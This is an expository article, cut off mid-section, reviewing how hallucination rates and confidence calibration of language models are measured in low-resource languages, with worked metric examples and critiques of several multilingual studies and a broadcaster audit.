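# Hallucination rates and calibration of language models in low-resource languages

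## What is measured: fabrication, confidence and low-resource languages

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers build it by fitting a large statistical model to an enormous body of writing. Most current models accept questions in dozens or hundreds of languages and answer in the language of the question, but much of the writing they learned from is in English, and most of the world's languages barely appear in it.

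Language models state falsehoods in well-formed sentences, often with great assurance. Researchers call this hallucination. They have studied whether it is more common in languages with little text, and whether a model's confidence drops along with its accuracy in those languages. Both questions matter to a person reading an answer in Nepali or Amharic, who has to decide how much of it to believe. The published findings depend heavily on what each group of researchers chose to count.

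### Two senses of hallucination

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's text or instructions. In one of their examples, the user supplies a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". A reader can catch this error by comparing the two texts, without knowing any geography.

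Models make two kinds of errors about the world, and one is harder for a reader to check than the other. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone contradicts a known fact, which a reader can check in any encyclopaedia. A model that blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" has fabricated an animal, and a reader who searches for it will find nothing. Finding nothing in English is fairly good evidence that the animal never existed, but it is weaker evidence in a language with little written material, where searches for many true statements also find nothing.

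Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that hallucination should be distinguished from factual error. They call output a hallucination when it is not consistent with the model's training data or the user's input. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023 and a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics were held. After the 2024 Games in Paris, "Tokyo" is out of date, but it agrees with the training text, so it is a factual error and not a hallucination. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true. A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, is also a hallucination.

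This distinction has some merit because the two problems have different remedies. Declining to answer keeps a model from inventing a bookstore but does not correct what it gets wrong about Paris. The distinction is hard to apply, however, because outsiders seldom know what is in the training text. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, which is reasonable in English but much less so in a language with a few thousand articles. Research across many languages therefore needs to define hallucination more widely, as content that a model states as fact but that is false, invented or unsupported by the source it was given.

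The hallucination rate is the share of output that fits this description, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the unit counted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses two units. For answers that draw on a supplied text, one unsupported passage makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. For long encyclopaedic answers, a second model splits the text into claims and checks each against Wikipedia. An answer with twenty claims, one of them false, has a rate of 5% by claim and 100% by answer, and counting tokens would give a third figure.

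### Wrong answers, invented answers and no answer

Abstention is the refusal to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, distinguishes full abstention, such as "I don't know", from partial abstention, in which the model follows such a statement with a guess.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none had the right title or year.

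Scattered answers like these look like guesses. A model that gave the same wrong date every time would more probably have learned it from its training text, but a test that marks only one answer per question cannot distinguish guesses from learned errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that an answer may be right but missing from the list of accepted spellings. That risk is presumably greater in languages where foreign names have several transliterations. Counting wrong answers is therefore an imperfect way to measure fabrication, and marking errors may explain some of the gap between languages.

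Abstentions make a larger difference. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions with a separate category for "not attempted". OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on this test. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

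Kalai and colleagues argue that this way of marking does harm by encouraging models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and a blank or an error earns nothing, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Most benchmarks mark this way, and developers tune their models to do well on them.

Two quantities from Wen and colleagues separate willingness to answer from reliability. Leaving aside questions that have no answer:

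coverage = (correct + wrong) / (correct + wrong + abstained)

reliable accuracy = correct / (correct + wrong)

For gpt-5-thinking-mini these are 48% and 46%, and for o4-mini 99% and 24%. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test of factual recall from the model evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses a third convention. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. The table shows how the choice of denominator changes the rate for the same two sets of answers.

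| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Under the last convention, a model that gets most questions right can still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate would be near 57%. Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, 4%, and a very small model called LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. A model can reach a rate this low by declining to answer most questions.

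Accuracy can also mislead in comparisons between languages. A model that says "I don't know" more often in Amharic than in English will have lower accuracy in Amharic, even if it states no more falsehoods. If it guesses instead, its accuracy may rise slightly while the number of falsehoods rises sharply.

### Ranking languages by their text

A low-resource language has little digital text for training, however many people speak it. The usual ranking comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by their amounts of labelled data and plain text. Labelled data, to which people have added answers, translations or grammatical tags, was measured by the number of entries in two large catalogues. Plain text was measured by the number of Wikipedia pages.

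| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages and has virtually no text, labelled or unlabelled. Class 3 has a strong presence on the web but few labelled collections. Class 4 has about as much unlabelled text as class 5 but less labelled data. Joshi and colleagues group classes 0 to 2 together as languages with limited data or none. This is a sensible cutoff for "low-resource", although not everyone uses it.

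The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its class. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, X, with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and Y, with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) lists speaker counts and classes for 18 languages, and the two show little relation. Basque, with 750,000 speakers, is in class 4. Swahili, with 82 million, is in class 2, as is Icelandic, with 321,000. Nepali, with nearly 16 million, is in class 1. The larger Nigerian languages also have many speakers and little text. A language needs digital text to rank high, and a small community with good digital infrastructure can produce more of it than a large one without it.

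Wikipedia is a convenient measure, but it may make low-resource languages look better supplied with text than they are. A language's share of web text should be closer to what a model learns from, because developers take much of their training text from the open web. Joshi and colleagues also examined web text and found it more lopsided, with classes 1 to 3 represented comparatively fairly on Wikipedia but not on the web.

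Other researchers rank languages differently. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions in 23 languages, includes the number of speakers, which Joshi and colleagues left out, among its criteria. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) proposes eleven dimensions and five levels, arguing that "low-resourced" has no scientific use until it is defined. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) uses a later revision of the six classes and compares them with the holdings of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. At least three quarters of the class 0 languages had nothing there. Because the same language can be low-resource in one study and medium-resource in another, it helps to check which languages a study covers before relying on its label.

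The ideal measure would be the amount of text in each language used to train the model under test, but developers rarely publish it. The Joshi classes, now six years old, are a substitute, and they predict performance only loosely. In da Silva and Eicher's reading test, performance relative to English fell less in Swahili (class 2) than in Portuguese (class 4).

### Why grammar needs less text than facts

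A model can write a language well while having learned little of what people have written in it, partly because developers train a single model on all the languages together. Much of what the model learns from one language can be used in another, so Nepali text mainly has to supply what is specific to Nepali, such as its vocabulary, endings and word order. These features recur on every page, whereas the name of a district's health officer may appear once or never.

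Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical basis for this contrast in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They show that facts without repeated support in the training text lead to unavoidable errors, even if all of that text is true, while recurring patterns such as grammar do not.

Their 2025 paper sets out the argument by way of an easier task. Take a mixture of sentences, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and ask which is which. Any language model can serve as the judge: accept a sentence if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and reject it otherwise. Let m be the share of sentences that this judge misclassifies. The share of errors in the text the model itself generates then obeys

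error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid sentences, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. No pattern connects a name to a date, so on birthdays missing from the training text the judge does no better than a coin, m is close to one half, and the lower bound on the error rate is close to 1. Spelling is another matter. The pattern is learnable, m is close to zero and the bound has no force.

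As a corollary, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model that has completed only its first training stage to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach it to abstain.

Neither paper compares languages, so the step from rare facts to low-resource languages is an inference, though a natural one. As the amount of text in a language shrinks, individual facts become rare long before grammatical patterns do, so a model should write correct sentences with unreliable content. This prediction could fail if facts the model learned from English are available to it in Nepali, since the shortage of Nepali text would then matter less. It could also fail for class 0, the languages with the least text, where there may be too little even to learn the grammar.

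### Confidence, calibration and ranking

Confidence is a number or a wording that shows how likely an answer is to be right by the model's own estimate. It comes in two forms. Internal confidence is a quantity that researchers compute, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its output or from the agreement among repeated answers. Stated confidence is what the model writes in its reply, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, obtain it in four ways. They read off the probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice question, put the question ten times and take the share of the commonest answer, ask for a percentage, and ask for a hedged sentence whose wording they convert to a range of numbers using the judgements of native speakers. The four need not agree. (All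 seven of their languages, it should be said, are well-resourced ones.)

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model holds at 80%, 80% are right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and computes

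ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

with the sum running over the groups b. Here n(b) is the number of answers in a group, N the total, acc(b) the share of the group that is right and conf(b) its average confidence. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score dispenses with groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c(i) − y(i))²

where c(i) is the confidence in answer i and y(i) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

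AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in two languages and attaches 80% confidence to every answer. It gets 75 right in language A and 35 right in language B. All the answers fall into a single group, so the ECE is |0.75 − 0.80| = 0.05 in A and |0.35 − 0.80| = 0.45 in B. The model is badly overconfident in B because its confidence did not fall with its accuracy. This can happen without any special fault in the way it handles confidence in B.

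If the answers in language B stayed the same but the model gave 93% confidence to the 35 right ones and 73% to the 65 wrong ones, its average confidence would still be 80%. The ranking would be perfect, because every right answer would have higher confidence than every wrong one. Calibration would still be very poor, because a reader who trusted the numbers would expect about three in four of the 73% answers to be right, when all of them are wrong. If the model instead gave every answer 35% confidence, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the right answers.

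| | Right | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 75 | 80% throughout | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Language B | 35 | 80% throughout | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Language B, ranked | 35 | 93% if right, 73% if wrong | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Language B, flat | 35 | 35% throughout | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

The third row has a slightly worse ECE than the row above, but its confidence scores are far more useful because withholding every answer with confidence below 80% would remove all 65 errors and keep all 35 correct answers. The Brier score reflects this improvement because it depends on ranking as well as calibration. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all hundred answers from the third row into one group lowers it from 0.50 to 0.45, because underconfidence in the right answers partly offsets overconfidence in the wrong ones.

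All three measures treat each answer as either right or wrong. Low confidence does not by itself indicate fabrication. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 ways of computing a model's uncertainty on three older open models and four test sets, and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

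## Estimates of how much of a long answer is fabricated

A long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones. To estimate the false share, researchers divide the answer into pieces and check each against a text they trust. Their methods vary, and they disagree about whether the false share is higher in low-resource languages.

### A corrected count in 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) made the broadest estimate in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* They collected answers in 30 languages from 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial assistants. For each language, the researchers randomly selected up to a thousand Wikipedia articles and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write two questions answerable from each article. The models answered the resulting 51,133 questions, based on 25,685 articles, in free text.

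The researchers could not check that many answers by hand, so they trained a detector, a model that takes an article and an answer and labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. To create the training data, they machine-translated about 30,000 English examples with planted errors into all 30 languages.

A detector misses some hallucinations and flags some sound text. Its precision is the share of flagged tokens that are real hallucinations, and its recall is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. With both numbers in hand, one can correct the raw count:

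hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Suppose a detector with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.8 flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens. Of those, 700 are real hallucinations. They make up 80% of all hallucinated tokens, so the total is 700 / 0.8 = 875, and the hallucination rate is 8.75% rather than the 10% given by the raw count.

Measuring precision and recall requires text whose errors are already known, so the researchers had GPT-4 write short passages in each language and then insert six kinds of error, including wrong names, invented things and unverifiable claims. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, they also paid people to mark the errors without showing them where GPT-4 had inserted any. For the other 25 languages, they treated GPT-4's record of its insertions as correct.

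Each model hallucinated between 7% and 12% of its tokens on average across the languages. Google's two Gemma 2 models had the lowest rates, and a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 had the highest. As a group, models with up to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than those with 7 to 9 billion. Sindhi had the lowest rate of any language (5.83%), although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and Hebrew had the highest (16.81%). Across all 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

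Models wrote longer answers in the languages they were better at, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total. But the share of tokens that were hallucinated was almost uncorrelated with answer length (a correlation of −0.05).

If this result holds generally, the argument from rare facts makes a wrong prediction.

### How far to trust the missing link

The two extremes of the ranking, Hebrew and Sindhi, depend heavily on the correction. In Hebrew the detector had a precision of 83% and a recall of only 33%, so the formula multiplies the raw count by about 2.5. In Sindhi, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 69%, it multiplies by about 1.2. Undoing the correction leaves roughly 6.7% of tokens flagged in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi, so most of the gap between the two languages comes from the multiplier. The large Hebrew multiplier is right if the detector misses two thirds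 of the hallucinations in ordinary Hebrew answers, but the only evidence for that is a set of errors that GPT-4 inserted and labelled.

Five languages also have human labels, which can give different estimates from GPT-4's labels. With GPT-4's labels, the estimated hallucination rate for Meta's Llama-3-8B was 11.5% in German and 9.2% in Arabic. With human labels, it was 8.7% in German and 10.2% in Arabic, so the order of the two languages reversed.

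Obaid ul Islam and colleagues defend the substitution by citing a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between the two sets of estimates across five languages and three models. This correlation is weaker support than it looks, because both sets start from the same counts of flagged tokens and differ only in the multiplier. They would tend to rise and fall together even if the multipliers were poor. The human labels also depended partly on GPT-4. Candidates had to reach 40% agreement with its labels to join the study, and where five people had marked the same passage, the researchers kept the version closest to GPT-4's.

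*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes another source of human labels, a shared task called Mu-SHROOM in which teams competed to find hallucinated passages that annotators had marked in 14 languages. Eight of these languages, including Basque, Catalan and Hindi, are among the 25 for which the 30-language estimate relies on GPT-4 alone.

The estimates also have a statistical problem that better labels would not fix, because a detector's precision depends on how common errors are in the text. If a detector catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones, its precision is 90% in test passages where 30% of tokens are hallucinated. In natural answers where 5% are hallucinated, it makes almost as many wrong flags as right ones, and its precision is 51%. Applying the 90% figure to those answers would give an estimated rate of 8.7% instead of 5%. For a language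 with a true rate of 10%, the same procedure would give 13%, so a twofold difference between the two languages would appear as 1.5-fold. The planted errors were dense, as annotators marked almost four per passage of three to five sentences. This bias would make a real link between hallucination rates and language resources harder to see, though it could not by itself produce Sindhi's low rate.

The choice of articles probably worked in the same direction. The researchers used only articles of at least 2,000 characters with a minimum record of collaborative editing, and they left out any that carried a warning such as "Unreferenced". Sindhi contributed 519 articles and Hindi 186, compared with 999 for Hebrew. This filter makes the reference more reliable, but in a small Wikipedia the articles that pass it cover the best-documented topics, which are also likely to be the most common in a model's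 training data. The test therefore leaves out more obscure topics, such as a local official someone might ask about in Sindhi.

The researchers had planned to cover more low-resource languages, but dropped many, including Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test material. A correlation over the remaining 30 languages therefore cannot show what happens in the languages with the fewest resources. English, at the high-resource end of the scale, is also missing.

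The reference was also limited to the text before an article's first heading, so a true detail from further down the page could count as unverifiable. Models that write longer answers in well-resourced languages have more opportunity to add such details, which could raise the measured rates in the languages where one would expect low ones.

The same study also found that models officially supporting more languages hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049. Those figures imply only five data points, ranging from Gemma 2, which officially supports only English, to EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages. The model families also differ in their training text, their tuning and the companies that built them. The increase in hallucination with wider language coverage was larger in small models, which makes sense if many languages compete for limited capacity, but there are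 too few families to separate that explanation from the others.

The study therefore gives good evidence that small models fabricate a noticeable share of their text in both well-resourced and moderately resourced languages, but much weaker evidence that a language's resources make no difference to that share.

### Biographies split into single facts

Other researchers count facts instead of tokens. They usually use FActScore, which Min and colleagues published for English in 2023. One model breaks a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. A program retrieves passages from a reference such as Wikipedia, and a model judges whether they support each fact. The score is the share of supported facts, so a higher score means less hallucination. Researchers usually test on biographies because they contain many dates, places and offices that a reader can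 check.

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, applied the method to 19 languages and six open models from the Llama-3, Aya-23 and Qwen2 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They asked for biographies of 485 people who have Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, did the splitting and judging, and answers with fewer than ten facts lost marks for brevity. The researchers ran the test in three ways:

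- They asked in English for a biography in the target language, translated the answer into English and checked it against English Wikipedia.
- They asked in the target language, translated the answer and checked it against English Wikipedia.
- They asked in the target language and checked the answer against the Wikipedia in that language, without translating.

They grouped the languages by share of Common Crawl. English is its own group, and the low group consists of Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese. Each cell gives the average score, with the average number of facts per biography in brackets.

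| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% (79) | 71.8% (82) | 70.3% (103) |
| High | 70.2% (68) | 69.3% (73) | 58.5% (65) |
| Medium | 64.7% (54) | 61.3% (59) | 47.8% (49) |
| Low | 56.9% (38) | 47.6% (34) | 44.4% (53) |

In every column, the score is lower for languages with fewer resources. In the middle column, roughly 28% of the facts lack support in English, compared with 52% in the low group. Biographies in the low group also contain fewer facts, so each has about 18 unsupported facts, compared with about 23 in English. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found more hallucinated material in the languages where models write more, but the two studies differ on the share of the text that is hallucinated.

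Some of the decline comes from the measuring procedure. For English, the second and third columns should be almost the same test, since nothing needs translating and both use English Wikipedia as the reference. Yet the average number of facts is 82 in one and 103 in the other, and the scores differ by 1.5 points. Differences of that size between languages are therefore not worth interpreting, but the difference between English and the low group is 24 points.

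A more serious doubt comes from a check in which Chataigner and colleagues put human-written Wikipedia pages through the procedure and scored them against English Wikipedia. English pages scored between 90% and 100% against themselves, which shows some error in the judging. Translated pages from other Wikipedias scored much lower, because they contain facts that the English page lacks or states differently. An accurate biography in Tamil would presumably lose marks for the same reason.

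The researchers also removed answers in the wrong language, which affected the low group most. The models rarely wrote in Javanese or Malay when asked, so the scores for those languages are based on few answers. The first column may benefit from a similar filter. Prompting in English raised the low group's score by nine points, but it also made models more likely to answer in the wrong language, and the remaining answers may not be typical.

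### When the reference is thin

Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, examined each step of the method separately. They asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 for biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, which they treated as high-, medium- and low-resource languages. They hired two native speakers of each language to check the facts.

Every automatic step got worse in Bengali. When GPT-3.5 split sentences into facts, it made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. GPT-4's error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.14. The search for evidence deteriorated even more. On translated material, a multilingual retrieval program found the original English program's top-ranked passage 86% of the time in English and 52% in Bengali. None of the models that judged the facts was reliable in all three languages. GPT-4 gave scores that were too high,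 and Gemini Pro gave scores that were too low.

The choice of reference had the largest effect on the estimates. For 32 biographies in each language, the native speakers checked every fact first against one Wikipedia page in that language and then against the whole internet.

| Share of facts supported | GPT-4, Wikipedia page | GPT-4, internet | Gemini Pro, Wikipedia page | Gemini Pro, internet |
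|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% | 57.8% | 82.0% |

GPT-4 appears far less truthful in Bengali than in Spanish when its answers are checked against Wikipedia, but about equally truthful in both when they are checked against the internet, where Arabic scores lowest. Gemini Pro shows the same pattern. More than a third of what GPT-4 wrote in Bengali was missing from the Bengali Wikipedia page, but nearly all of that missing material was true.

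In the larger set of 100 requests per language, Kim and colleagues scored only biographies that they judged relevant, so the scores do not show that GPT-4 was as reliable in Bengali as in Spanish. It wrote a similar number of relevant biographies in Spanish (72) and Bengali (68). But in Spanish it declined 27 requests, saying it did not know, and wrote one irrelevant biography, while in Bengali it declined 3 and wrote 29 irrelevant ones. The scores do not reflect this difference, which a reader who asked for a biography would notice.

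The evidence is mixed on whether translating everything into English avoids the weak steps. *Multi-FAct* (2024), an earlier multilingual version of FActScore, reports that translation barely alters the estimate. Its test used human-labelled English biographies translated into other languages, so it did not include the errors that models make when they write in another language. With biographies that models had written in each language, Kim and colleagues found that translation made weaker judges more accurate in Arabic and Bengali, but made GPT-4 less accurate on Gemini Pro's texts in all three languages. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a more recent test of long answers in English and Chinese, found that automatic scores on translated data were 7.8% below human judgements.

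These results weaken the case from the 19-language study but do not refute it. Limited Wikipedia content can explain much of the decline in the column that uses each language's own Wikipedia, but it cannot explain the decline in the columns that use English Wikipedia for every language, particularly as the 485 people were disproportionately American and English Wikipedia covers them well.

### Answers drawn from a supplied article

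One way to deal with a missing reference is to give the model a text and check only whether its answer is faithful to that text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) does this for English, German, Danish and Icelandic with a test called MultiWikiQHalluA. Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer word for word, so the test measures only faithfulness hallucinations.

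GPT-5-mini created training data for the detectors by rewriting correct answers into plausible false ones, mostly with subtle changes to names, dates or numbers, and marking every altered stretch. Five models were then measured. For three of them, the table shows the share of tokens that were hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token.

| | Qwen3-0.6B, tokens | Qwen3-0.6B, answers | Qwen3-14B, tokens | Qwen3-14B, answers | Cogito-Llama-70B, tokens | Cogito-Llama-70B, answers |
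|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 8% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 17% | 26% | 15% | 19% |

The languages rank in the same order for every model and both units, with Icelandic always worst. Larger models do much better than the smallest, but even the 70-billion-parameter model's token rate is about seven times as high in Icelandic as in English.

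The design explains part of the contrast with the 30-language study. A model that answers from memory can fail because it never learned a fact. Here the passage contains the fact, so a failure means that the model misread the passage or did not keep to it. A shortage of Icelandic text could cause such failures even if it did not change how much a model knows about the world.

Detector errors also make these rates uncertain. Thoresen and Smart report detector accuracy only for Danish and German, at about 90% of tokens. An error rate of 10% on the test material is higher than most of the hallucination rates in the table, and they did not correct the counts for precision and recall. They warn that false positives may inflate the rates, especially in lower-resource languages, where the training signal is noisier. The comparison between Danish and German is more reliable because the detector performed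 almost equally well in both, and all five models still had higher rates in Danish. For Icelandic, where they report no detector accuracy, it is unknown how much of the 15% to 36% is due to the models and how much to the detector.

### Journalists' reviews of live assistants

All of these studies test models in a laboratory, and mostly small ones. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, instead asked journalists to grade the products that people use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation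 of fact from opinion.

Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. The accuracy figure is the closest to a per-answer hallucination rate, but it is broader because the EBU counts outdated information as well as fabrication. Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones chosen by individual broadcasters, the assistants refused to answer 17, or 0.5%.

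The audit is weaker evidence about smaller languages than its coverage suggests. Grouping the answers by broadcaster and language gives 23 sets of about 120 answers each, and the share with significant accuracy problems ranges from 8% to 40%. If the true share were 20% everywhere, chance would put about 95% of such sets between 13% and 27%, so the extremes probably reflect real differences. These may be due to the language, but also to how strictly a newsroom graded, how much it had published on the topic or how its website was set up. The published range does not identify the broadcasters at either end, and the EBU cautions that it did not design the study to compare languages.

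Two observations do point to a disadvantage outside English. Answers in English were significantly more likely to include at least one link to a source. The Georgian broadcaster GPB also found that the assistants mostly used English-language summaries even when told to use GPB's site. A Georgian reader would then have to check the claim in English, if the answer included a link. No African, South Asian or Latin American broadcaster took part, so the audit provides no evidence about most low-resource languages.

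The multilingual figures describe the free assistants of mid-2025, which have changed since. In the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published that July, still cites the multilingual figure of 45%.

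### Why the estimates conflict

Hallucination rates are usually lower when measured by token than by fact. If only the year is wrong in "She was born in Dhaka in 1931 and studied law", a third of the facts are false but only a tenth of the tokens, counting each word as one token. The 7% to 12% from one study therefore does not contradict the 28% to 52% from another. The unit can also change the gap between languages. In Thoresen and Smart's results for Qwen3-0.6B, the rate for Icelandic is about twice the rate for Danish by token but only 15% higher by answer.

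Counting tokens also makes languages harder to compare, because tokenizers are trained mainly on well-resourced languages and split unfamiliar words into more pieces. This does not change the rate if true and false words split equally. But names and places may well split more than common words, and models often get them wrong. Thoresen and Smart suspect that tokenization inflates their rates for this reason. Counting facts avoids the problem but relies on a model to find the facts.

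Answer length matters because a model that writes less can keep to what is best known. In the 19-language study, biographies in the low group had fewer than half as many facts as English ones when the prompt was in the target language and the reference was English Wikipedia. A larger share of their text lacked support, even though shorter text should be easier to get right, so the gap might be wider at equal length. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares biographies of nearly equal length. A model made about 12.7 claims per biography in English and 11.7 in Hindi, and got 41% of them right in English and 27% in Hindi. The same experiments show that a shorter answer can score higher while containing fewer correct claims. After one form of additional training on material about cities, the share of correct claims in Hindi rose to 34%, but the number of claims fell to 3.4 per biography and the number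 of correct ones fell from 3.2 to 1.1.

Detector errors can bias estimates in either direction. False alarms raise a language's estimated hallucination rate, and missed hallucinations lower it. Correcting for the misses can raise the estimate too far if the detector's recall is poorly estimated, as may have happened in Hebrew. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) suggests that detection weakens less than the models' own accuracy in low-resource languages, but even a small loss is enough to distort estimates of 5% or 10%.

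The choice of reference text probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Checking a Bengali biography against a short Bengali page exaggerates the gap between languages, because true facts count as fabricated when the page omits them. Choosing only topics with long, well-edited pages hides the gap, because it leaves out the questions on which a model is most likely to fabricate. Comparisons that use English Wikipedia for every language are the least affected by these problems, and they show a higher share of unsupported facts in languages with less text. They cover biographies of internationally known people written by models from 2024, and the size of the gap is uncertain because even accurate pages from other Wikipedias score lower when checked against the English one.

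## Asking the same question in different languages

Long answers differ between languages in topic, length and reference text, and any of these differences can look like a difference in truthfulness. Short questions with one known answer avoid most of this problem, because researchers can ask a model the same question in several languages and mark every reply against the same answer.

A model can answer a question wrongly in Yorùbá for two reasons. It may give Nigeria's fertility rate correctly in English but not in Yorùbá, or it may never have learned the figure and get it wrong in both. The language effect is the accuracy a model loses when it gets the same question in another language, and the knowledge effect is the accuracy it loses because it hasn't learned the fact in any language. Better handling of Yorùbá would reduce only the language effect.

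### Nigerian statistics in five languages

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi et al., 2026) measured both effects with one set of questions. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about demographic and health statistics, such as fertility rates, census methods and survey findings, and translated them into English. Each question has a version about Nigeria, one about the United Kingdom and one about the United States, with answers from each country's official statistics. Across the five languages and three countries, this makes 1,500 items per model.

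The researchers tested six large models from American, European and Chinese companies and two 8-billion-parameter models adapted to African languages. Claude Opus 5 marked the replies as right or wrong, ignoring differences in rounding and formatting. It also marked its own replies, which probably matters little because most answers are numbers. The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models.

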